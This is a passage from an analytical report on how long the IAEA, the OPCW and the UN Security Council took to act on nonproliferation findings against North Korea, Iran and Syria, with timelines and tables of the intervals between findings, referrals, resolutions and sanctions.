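The freeze lasted eight years. By 2002 the reactor project was far behind schedule. In October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the group building the reactors suspended the oil deliveries. According to an IAEA chronology, North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors to leave on 27 December.

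This time the problem could be detected without laboratory analysis, but the Board still gave North Korea another chance on 6 January 2003. North Korea responded by announcing its final withdrawal from the NPT. On 12 February, 52 days after North Korea started cutting the seals, the Board found it in "further non-compliance" and referred it to the Council again.

The Council sent the agency's letter to its members' experts before discussing it (UN News, *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*). The permanent members' experts then talked for several weeks, while China and Russia objected to the Council taking up the case at all (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, 2003). The full Council discussed North Korea on 9 April, 56 days after the agency's referral.

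The Council took no formal position that spring, not even one as mild as its statement of April 1993. VOA's *Security Council Fails to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003) and the US government's own news service, the Washington File (2003), both report that the members did not agree on a statement. RFE/RL (2003) reports only that the Council's president, the Mexican ambassador, told journalists that the members were concerned and planned no more talks on the subject that month. Findlay writes that the Council called on North Korea to "remedy urgently" its noncompliance, but those words come from the IAEA Board's resolution of 12 February (IAEA 2003).

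The United States had wanted a condemnation. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, replied that condemnations would not help without direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang. North Korea had said that it would treat a condemnation as a prelude to war. American troops were entering central Baghdad that day. A recent commentary from North Korea's ruling party, quoted by the Acronym Institute, had defended the withdrawal as a way to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq".

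Later that month North Korea told American officials for the first time that it had nuclear weapons, according to a study by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. In August North Korea began the Six-Party Talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

The Council adopted no resolution on North Korea until 15 July 2006, and even then it was responding to North Korea's test-firing of seven missiles ten days earlier, not to its nuclear programme. In Resolution 1695, the Council demanded that North Korea suspend its missile programme and told states to prevent transfers of missile technology to it, but did not invoke Chapter VII.

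In early October 2006, North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear device. On 4 October, all Council members expressed strong concern but disagreed on how to respond, according to UN News' *DPR Korea* (2006). North Korea carried out the test on 9 October. The Council then took only five days to unanimously adopt Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions under Chapter VII.

| Step | 1993 referral | 2003 referral |
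|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Summer 1992 | 22 December 2002 |
| Board makes its finding and decides to refer the case | 1 April 1993 | 12 February 2003 |
| Next Council resolution | 11 May 1993 (40 days later) | 15 July 2006 (1,249 days later) |
| First binding sanctions | None before 2006 | 14 October 2006 (1,340 days after referral) |

The Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea three years and eight months after the 2003 referral and thirteen and a half years after the initial referral.

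### Could faster action have prevented the test?

The Council's delay only partly explains how North Korea got the bomb. Any plutonium that North Korea separated between 1989 and 1991 was out of reach before the first inspector arrived. The safeguards agreement was already overdue in those years, and that earlier delay may have mattered more than the Council's 40-day delay in 1993.

A tougher resolution in 1993 might have helped inspectors see the waste sites or preserve the evidence in the reactor. They would then have known roughly how much plutonium was missing, though they would still have had to find it. But North Korea might have refused to comply. It had announced its withdrawal from the NPT over a demand to inspect two sites, and it left the IAEA over the loss of a small aid budget.

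The claim is strongest for early 2003. When the inspectors left, the rods from 1994 were still available for reprocessing, and North Korea did not announce that it had finished reprocessing them until October. The Board took 47 days after the expulsion to refer the case. If the Council had imposed sanctions on the day of the referral, and they had taken 60 days to have an effect, as in the earlier spent-fuel example, the pressure would have begun in mid-April, 107 days after the expulsion. That is longer than the three months the IAEA assumes it takes to turn irradiated fuel into bomb parts. North Korea may have worked more slowly, so sanctions could have taken effect while it was still reprocessing. But they would have needed full support from China, which did not want even a statement.

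The sanctions of 2006 did not end the programme either. The Open Nuclear Network (2026), a research group in Vienna, writes that North Korea's nuclear facilities have operated and expanded for years. This is weak evidence about what sanctions would have done in 2003, because a government that had not yet tested a bomb might have reacted differently.

China and Russia wanted talks instead of Council action, and the 1994 talks offer some support for that choice. North Korea froze its plutonium production that June, before negotiating the final terms, and inspectors stayed to watch the fuel. The Six-Party Talks began without a freeze. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons, but it could keep working on them while the parties argued about how to carry out the promise, and it tested one 13 months later.

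The parties agreed on a new freeze only in February 2007, after the test. In July 2007, the IAEA verified that North Korea had shut down Yongbyon. North Korea ended all cooperation with the agency in April 2009, and the inspectors left again.

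## Why did Iran's case take years to reach the Council, both in 2006 and in 2026?

The Board has referred Iran to the Security Council twice, on 4 February 2006 and on 9 September 2026. Both times, it formally found Iran in noncompliance and then delayed the referral, by 133 days in the first case and 454 in the second. The IAEA Statute does not mention such a delay. Governments wanted one because they hoped Iran would make concessions to avoid a referral.

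### Two years without the word "noncompliance"

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. One, near Natanz, was a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Building it was not clearly a violation, because under the reporting rules that applied to Iran at the time, Iran had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

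Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as the IAEA's Director General, first saw Natanz in February 2003. More than 100 centrifuges stood in a pilot plant, and Iran was building underground halls for about 50,000. On 6 June ElBaradei reported to the Board in writing that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. For example, Iran had not told the agency that it imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991.

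The Board responded in June with a summary by its chair, and in September with a resolution that gave Iran until the end of October to account for everything. The foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom then flew to Tehran, where Iran promised full disclosure, a suspension of enrichment and wider access for inspectors. The United States wanted the Board to refer the case to the Council, while the three European countries wanted to keep it with the Board as long as Iran cooperated.

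On 10 November ElBaradei reported that Iran had now admitted enriching a little uranium, separating a little plutonium, and hiding its centrifuge programme for 18 years. In its resolution of 26 November, the Board deplored Iran's "failures" and "breaches" but did not call them noncompliance, because a formal finding would have obliged it to report the matter to the Security Council.

The Board made the finding on 24 September 2005, citing breaches listed in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, so it had had grounds to act for 684 days. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan later forwarded the case file to the Council, and its contents suggest how the Board spent the time. The file, *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006), includes nine Board resolutions on Iran. The finding is in the eighth and the referral is in the ninth.

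Iran's behaviour had changed more than the evidence had between the two dates. Its first suspension was incomplete, and it kept making centrifuge parts for some of 2004. In November 2004 it agreed with the Europeans in Paris to stop all work related to enrichment, including conversion, the chemical step that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. In August 2005 Iran rejected a European offer for a long-term settlement and restarted conversion at its plant in Isfahan. The Board made its finding less than seven weeks later, by 22 votes to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 abstentions.

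### From the finding to the first sanctions

The September resolution did not refer Iran to the Council, but left the Board to settle the "timing and content" of the report later. In the meantime, Russia proposed enriching uranium for Iran on Russian territory.

Inspectors also made some progress. According to the file that Annan forwarded, Iran let them take samples at Parchin, a military site, on 1 November. It also showed them a 15-page document from its black-market suppliers on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. Iran said it had never asked for the document and would not give the agency a copy.

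On 3 January 2006, Iran announced that it would resume enrichment research. A week later it removed the agency's seals from equipment at Natanz and two other sites. At a meeting in London at the end of January, Russia and China now agreed with the United States and the three Europeans that the Board would report Iran to the Council, on the condition that the Council take no action before March. On 4 February, the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran.

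| Interval | Length | What Iran's enrichment programme did |
|---|---|---|
| First critical report (6 June 2003) to finding (24 September 2005) | 841 days | Iran began testing centrifuges with uranium at Natanz in mid-2003, suspended enrichment that November and restarted conversion in August 2005 |
| Finding to referral (4 February 2006) | 133 days | Conversion continued. Iran removed the seals in January and refitted the pilot plant, but had not begun to enrich |
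| Referral to first resolution (31 July 2006) | 177 days | Enrichment restarted in February. In April 164 linked centrifuges reached about 3.5 per cent |
| First resolution to sanctions (23 December 2006) | 145 days | Iran started a second group of 164 centrifuges in October |

The Council issued a presidential statement on 29 March, 53 days after the referral, calling on Iran to suspend enrichment and asking the IAEA to report back in 30 days. Iran did not suspend enrichment. In June the permanent members and Germany offered Iran trade and nuclear technology, and Iran said it would answer in late August.

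On 31 July, without waiting for the answer, the Council adopted Resolution 1696 by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. The resolution made the suspension compulsory and gave Iran until 31 August to comply. When Iran did not comply, the members spent almost four months negotiating sanctions. Russia obtained an exemption for the power reactor it was building at Bushehr. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned the sale of enrichment and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of listed companies and officials.

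The sanctions came 322 days after the referral and 1,296 days (more than three and a half years) after the first critical report. Nearly two thirds of those 1,296 days passed before the Board made a finding.

The Council was slow, but Iran was still a long way from a bomb because building a centrifuge plant was slow too. Iran's early centrifuges could each do roughly 2 units of separation work a year, and enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units. The 328 machines running in December 2006 would have needed more than seven years to do that (5,000 ÷ (328 × 2) ≈ 7.6).

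But the first sanctions hardly affected the programme. By November 2007 Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, enough at the same rate to produce one bomb's worth of material in about ten months. Iran did not accept limits on enrichment until an interim deal in November 2013, almost seven years after Resolution 1737. By then it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and the United States and the European Union had added much harsher sanctions on oil and banking. Most of the response time was therefore spent waiting for sanctions to have an effect, and a quicker Council vote would have done little to shorten it.

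### Did the first delay buy anything?

Critics of the delay can cite a speech by Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator at the time and later its president. He told Iranian officials that Iran had installed equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans, and that the calm created by the talks had allowed it to finish the plant there. The Europeans had obtained a pause in enrichment, where Iran still had technical problems, and Iran used the pause to complete the step before enrichment.

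The other reading is that the threat of a referral was more useful than the referral itself. For about 27 months, from November 2003 until February 2006, Iran fed no uranium into its centrifuges and acted as if it had ratified the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003 because of international pressure. The Board had not yet referred Iran when that work stopped, but an American army was next door in Iraq, so the threat of a referral may not deserve much of the credit.

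Iran stopped voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol as soon as the Board referred it to the Council, and it restarted enrichment within days. The agency therefore lost some of its best access just when Iran had the most new activity to hide.

An earlier referral also probably would not have led to earlier sanctions. In April 2003 the Council could not agree on even a statement about North Korea, which had expelled its inspectors and left the NPT. Iran, by contrast, was still in the treaty and admitting inspectors. Russia and China abstained on the finding of September 2005 but voted for the referral a little over four months later, after Iran had turned down the European offer and broken the suspension. The failed talks probably helped to win those votes. The delay before 2006 looks more useful than wasteful, mainly because the centrifuges were idle for most of it and inspectors could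 verify this.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes the next day

The second case began in 2019, when inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Western officials suspect the particles come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran denies having had such a programme.

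The Board adopted five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 that called on Iran to cooperate. In its sixth, on 12 June 2025, it found Iran in noncompliance, about six years after the first evidence. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board complained that Iran had cleaned up locations and repeatedly failed to give technically credible explanations (IAEA, 2025).

Iran's enrichment programme moved faster than the dispute over old traces. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State estimated that Iran could produce material for a first bomb in one or two weeks. The 2015 deal was meant to keep that time at a year or more. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium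 enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

The Board again made a finding without a referral, as it had in 2005. The sponsors of the later referral recalled a "strong, shared desire" in June 2025 to give Iran more time, in a joint statement published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

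Israel attacked Iran the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Neither government had asked the Council for authority. The finding is unlikely to have caused Israel's attack, since its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. A referral on 12 June would have been useless for preventing either an Iranian bomb or a war, because Israel, one of the governments most worried about the bomb, was not going to wait for the Council.

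The IAEA can inform the Council quickly when it wants to. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported the attack to the Board and the Council on 13 June 2025, the day it began. The Board had made its finding a day earlier, but that finding was not formally referred to the Council until September 2026.

### Fifteen months of further chances

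The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, but nobody outside Iran knows how much of the enriched uranium survived. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The agency stopped inspections during the attacks and withdrew its staff for safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones.

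At its September 2025 meeting the Board again put off the referral. Grossi and Iran had just agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. In November the Board adopted a resolution that told Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and the Board put off the referral again in March.

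On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted another resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), calls verification of the enriched uranium "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within one month, but it had not seen any of it for a year. By July there were almost no inspections, and DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the Council that the IAEA had reported no safeguards work in the field (*USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, 2026).

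The Board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. As in 2006, the referral came in the Board's ninth resolution on the dispute.

Published accounts disagree about which finding the Board referred to the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. If that date is right, the Board took only 91 days to refer the case. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the September resolution (GOV/2026/61) reaffirmed findings from both years.

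The wording of the June 2026 resolution supports the earlier date. The Board "recalls" that Iran's failures constitute noncompliance and attributes that finding to its resolution of 12 June 2025. It also describes the report to the Council as already provided for in the 2025 resolution. The passage of GOV/2026/61 that Murphy quotes asks Grossi to send the Council the new resolution together with the previous ones, which Murphy identifies as those of June 2025 and June 2026. The operative finding is therefore from June 2025, so the interval is 454 days.

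The sponsors concluded that 454 days of patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. Iran blames the pressure. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, pointed out that Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum in Islamabad a week after the June 2026 resolution. According to Najafi, the Americans broke it within three weeks and resumed their attacks. Whoever was at fault, the memorandum shows that diplomacy was still possible during the delay. The cancelled inspection agreement of November 2025 suggests that another Board resolution could set diplomacy back.

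The delay of 2025–26 is nevertheless harder to defend than the one before 2006. This time Iran had not agreed to a verified suspension, and inspectors could not see what it was doing with the enriched uranium. The bombing probably slowed the programme, but it would have done so with or without a referral. If Iran had moved some of the uranium to a hidden workshop, each deferral would have given it another three months to work there.

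Waiting also did not win over Russia and China this time, though it had in 2006. They opposed the finding in 2025 and the referral in 2026. Murphy thought concrete Council action was unlikely because of their vetoes. The sponsors presented the vote mainly as a duty under the Statute and a defence of the agency's authority.

### Did the Board have the right to refer Iran?

The Arms Control Association reports that Russia, China and Iran issued a joint statement on the day of the vote, arguing that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Najafi made the fullest case, saying that Article XII.C of the Statute requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even a gram of nuclear material. He also noted that the Board had closed its investigation of Iran's past work in December 2015.

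These two objections are fairly weak. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's template agreement does not require proof of diversion, and the Board invoked it in June 2026. The Board's 2005 finding against Iran had also rested on unreported material and activities rather than proof. Inspectors found the uranium particles four years after the 2015 closure.

Najafi also argued that attacks during the war had made safe access "materially impossible". He added that the agency had itself pulled out its inspectors because of the danger. He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 allows a state to suspend a treaty obligation when the loss of something essential makes it temporarily impossible to perform, and Article 62 covers unforeseen and fundamental changes of circumstances. The International Court of Justice read both narrowly in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary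 and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

The British ambassador gave the Western reply in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026). Farrey acknowledged the safety concerns but said the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and could return at short notice. Farrey also said that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

Iran's concern about the danger is reasonable. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan. An inspector might reasonably have hesitated to travel to a site that either side could bomb again. But the danger does not explain why Iran sent no written account of its nuclear material. Farrey said that the agency had received no information about Iran's declared facilities and material since June,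 and did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant in Isfahan. The war also cannot excuse the conduct that the Board's finding covers, which took place between 2019 and 12 June 2025.

### A Council that could meet but not agree

Council members also disagreed about whether the Council could still discuss Iran. Russia argued that the Council's consideration of Iran ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired. Western members replied that the European parties to the deal had already used its snapback rule to restore the earlier resolutions, including 1696 and 1737. On their reading, UN sanctions had been back in force for almost a year when the Board made its second referral.

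Russia had raised the objection before the referral, at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026 recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). Russia and China repeated it in July. The British representative answered that the meeting followed the Council's decisions and procedures, according to UN Transcripts.

The objection could not keep Iran off the agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes such as whether to hold a meeting. The referral gave the Council's members little new information, because they were already receiving Grossi's reports on Iran. The veto did apply to new measures, and Russia and China used it on 17 September to block the renewal of a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions.

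The Council discussed Iran on 10 September, the day after the Board's vote. The British representative said that Iran's refusal to comply had left no choice but to act, and urged Iran to choose diplomacy (UK government, *A negotiated settlement is the only long term solution*).

The Council met again on 27 October, 48 days after the referral. Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access and said it was legally obliged to do so, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia rejected the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran accused the Council's Western members of staying silent about the attacks on its territory, according to Press TV's *Iran censures UN Security Council double standard on nuclear inspections* (2026).

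On 19 November 2026, 71 days after the second referral, Iran was still rejecting unlimited inspections. Najafi said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). At about the same point after the first referral, in March 2006, the Council had agreed on a statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment.

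## How long did findings on Syria take to produce Council action?

The Security Council took 37 days to act on a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013 and 319 days to respond to one in spring 2014. It never adopted a resolution on Syria's secretly built nuclear reactor or on a 2017 chemical attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The same government was responsible for the weapons and the reactor, and the same five countries held the veto throughout, so something else must explain the different responses.

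Chemical attacks also raise the question of who was responsible, which hardly came up in the nuclear cases. Inspectors who find an undeclared plant in Iran know whose it is. Traces of a nerve agent in a Syrian town show that someone used a chemical weapon, but in a civil war it could have been the government or one of the groups fighting it. Investigators therefore have to confirm that a chemical attack took place (detection) and establish who carried it out (attribution). For much of the war, separate bodies did these two jobs, and governments fought hardest over attribution.

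### Thirty-seven days after Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect. But a UN team was already in Damascus to investigate earlier alleged attacks, the first of them on 19 March. The team had needed five months to get into the country because Syria and the UN could not agree on which places it would visit. After the Ghouta attack, it reached the area within five days.

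The investigators reported on 16 September (PeaceWomen, *Syria (S/PV.7038)*, 2013). They had clear evidence of sarin rockets, but their mandate did not allow them to say who fired the rockets. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, while Russia suggested that rebels had staged the attack.

The Council was deadlocked when the attack happened. Russia and China had vetoed three draft resolutions on the war, and the Council had not adopted a resolution on Syria for 17 months. In late August, Britain proposed a resolution to authorise force, but the permanent members could not agree on it. US President Barack Obama then announced that he wanted to strike Syria and would ask Congress for approval.

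On 9 September, US Secretary of State John Kerry said that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over all its chemical weapons within a week. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. On 14 September they agreed in Geneva on a plan to eliminate the weapons, and Syria joined the Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted detailed procedures on 27 September. That evening, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made the procedures binding.

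The threat of force probably produced the bargain. The investigators' report can't have, because it came out two days later. Syria gave up its stockpile to avoid American air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and Russia had an interest in sparing an ally from them. Even under that threat, the Council did not agree until the United States and Russia had settled the terms between themselves, and then it took only 13 days. The threat was also in doubt, because the British parliament had voted against taking part and Obama looked likely to lose in Congress.

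The deal left punishment for later. In Resolution 2118, the Council decided that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply. The United States and Russia, which had written the deal, described this differently on the night of the vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). Kerry said that non-compliance would lead to Chapter VII action. Lavrov said that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII, that the text allowed no coercive measures, and that any violation must be "100 per cent proven". A penalty would thus need a further resolution, which Russia could veto, and Russia could always say that a violation had not been fully proven.

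The disarmament went quickly. Syria had to admit inspectors by 1 October, and the last of the chemicals it had declared left the country on 23 June 2014, 306 days after the attack. All of those chemicals and the 27 production facilities Syria declared have since been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

### Chlorine and the search for a culprit

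In April 2014, while Syria was still shipping out its declared chemicals, residents of several opposition-held villages reported that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin and has many ordinary uses, such as treating drinking water, so Syria could legally keep it. Using it as a weapon still violates the Convention.

The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission that month to establish whether the attacks had happened. In September 2014 the mission reported "with a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in Talmenes and two other villages. Witnesses described helicopters, which only the government had, but the mission had no mandate to conclude that the government was responsible.

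Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons after the Ghouta attack, so the Council could order their destruction without deciding who had fired the rockets. With chlorine, Syria denied using it and there was no stockpile to remove. The remaining option was to penalise those responsible, which the Council could not do without identifying them.

On 6 March 2015 the Council adopted Resolution 2209 by 14 votes to none, with Venezuela abstaining. It condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and repeated its threat of Chapter VII measures, but did not say who was responsible. Ten days later, chlorine killed a family of six in the town of Sarmin. On 7 August the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. The mechanism was not fully operational until November.

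| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attack on Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | – |
| OPCW mission confirms the use of chlorine | 10 September 2014 | 142 |
| Council condemns the use of chlorine (Resolution 2209) | 6 March 2015 | 177 |
| Council creates the Joint Investigative Mechanism (Resolution 2235) | 7 August 2015 | 154 |
| Mechanism blames the Syrian government | 24 August 2016 | 383 |
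| Russia and China veto sanctions | 28 February 2017 | 188 |

In August 2016, the investigators attributed the attacks on Talmenes and Sarmin to the Syrian armed forces, and in October they attributed a third chlorine attack to the same forces. They also found that Islamic State had used mustard gas in the town of Marea.

France, Britain and the United States then drafted a resolution to sanction people and companies linked to the attacks and to ban the supply of helicopters to Syria. The draft received the nine votes it needed on 28 February 2017, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against it.

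The vote on sanctions came 1,044 days after the attack on Talmenes. Just over half of that time, 537 days, passed between Resolution 2209 and the first attribution. If the fact-finding mission had been allowed to name a culprit in September 2014, the Council could have voted roughly two years earlier. But there is little reason to think Russia would have let the sanctions pass. Russia had voted to create the investigating body and then disputed the evidence when that body blamed an ally.

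### Khan Shaykhun and the end of the investigating body

On 4 April 2017 an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, in north-western Syria. Three days later the United States, without asking the Council for authority, fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase, which it said the aircraft had come from. On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have condemned the attack and required Syria to hand over its flight records.

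This time detection and attribution were fairly quick. The OPCW's fact-finding mission confirmed the use of sarin on 29 June, 86 days after the attack, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government on 26 October, after 205 days. Attribution had taken more than two years for Talmenes, but a permanent body with experienced staff could evidently do it in under seven months.

The Council had created the body for one year and extended it for another, and any permanent member could close it by vetoing a renewal. The mandate was due to expire in November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due, Russia vetoed an extension. Its ambassador argued, reasonably, that members should read the report before deciding. But Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November, after members had read the report, and a 30-day extension on 17 November, so the mandate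 expired.

Russia's main complaint about the report was that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. They considered the trip too dangerous and relied on witnesses, videos and samples. Their evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched an ingredient from Syria's own stockpile. This was strong evidence, though perhaps not the complete proof that Lavrov had demanded in 2013. Probably no investigator could have met that standard during a war, especially when the accused government controlled the airbase and the flight records.

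### The OPCW names the culprit itself

With the Council blocked, governments turned to the OPCW, where all members have a vote and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018 its Conference of the States Parties gave the organisation the power to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. The Director-General had the new Investigation and Identification Team in place a year later.

The team's first report, of 8 April 2020, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. On 24 and 30 March an Su-22 jet from Shayrat dropped a sarin bomb, and on 25 March a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital. The attacks affected at least 106 people, according to figures in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

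These attacks took place less than two weeks before the one on Khan Shaykhun, yet attribution took 1,111 days from the first of them, compared with 205 for Khan Shaykhun. This was partly because detection was slow, as the fact-finding mission did not report on the first two attacks until June 2018. By then, the Joint Investigative Mechanism had been gone for seven months. The OPCW then spent a year setting up a replacement, which delivered its report 285 days later. If a team had been ready in June 2018 and had worked at the same pace, it would have finished by the end of March 2019, about a year earlier.

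| Attack | Chemical use confirmed | Culprit named | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 26 days | Outside the investigators' mandate | Resolution 2118 after 37 days |
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | 142 days | 856 days | Resolution 2209 after 319 days, veto of sanctions after 1,044 |
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | 446 days | 1,111 days | OPCW suspends Syria's voting rights after 1,489 days |
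| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 86 days | 205 days | No Council resolution on the attack |

All the intervals in the table run from the day of the attack. They suggest that attribution causes delay, but that removing that delay is not enough to get a response. The Council acted fastest on Ghouta, where nobody had officially named a culprit, and failed to act on Khan Shaykhun, where investigators named one within seven months.

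The OPCW's own penalty took another year. On 9 July 2020, 92 days after the report on Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and clear up the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General reported on 14 October that Syria had done none of these things. The decision on a penalty then had to wait for the Conference, which voted on 21 April 2021, during the second part of its session. Nine days before the vote, the investigators had also blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018, which added to the pressure for a penalty, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*.

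The Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office. DW reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions, enough for the required two-thirds majority. According to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021), the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

This was close to the strongest penalty the OPCW could impose by itself, since the Convention does not allow it to expel a member, but it did Syria little harm. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes it as "largely symbolic", though it did signal that other states would not accept the attacks. The Conference sent its decision to the Security Council, and a UN disarmament official urged Syria to cooperate at the next UN briefing to Council members. Russia and China could still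 veto sanctions, and the Council imposed none.

### What inspectors found after the government fell

After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities opened the country to the OPCW, whose inspectors have been able to check how much the 2013 agreement missed. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 others, and by May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 of them. They had found buried barrels of chemical warfare agents, and then dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating.

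The OPCW had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014, so it detected this violation early. It had raised 26 issues by the time the government fell and had resolved only a few. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026, according to Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor (*Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

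Syria regained its voting rights on 9 July 2026, although it had not completed all three measures that the 2021 decision required first, which were originally due within 90 days. Nineteen of the 26 issues were still open. In November 2025, the Conference had allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", while stating that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Executive Council did so by consensus, with 67 states sponsoring the decision (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

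The exception seems sensible, because the new government had not carried out the attacks and was handing over documents to help investigate them. But this cooperation began with a change of government, more than three and a half years after the suspension, so it provides little evidence of whether the penalty would ever have worked on Assad.

### The reactor that Israel bombed first

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in Syria's eastern desert, which Israel believed was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about the building before the strike. The United States shared its intelligence with the agency in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site.

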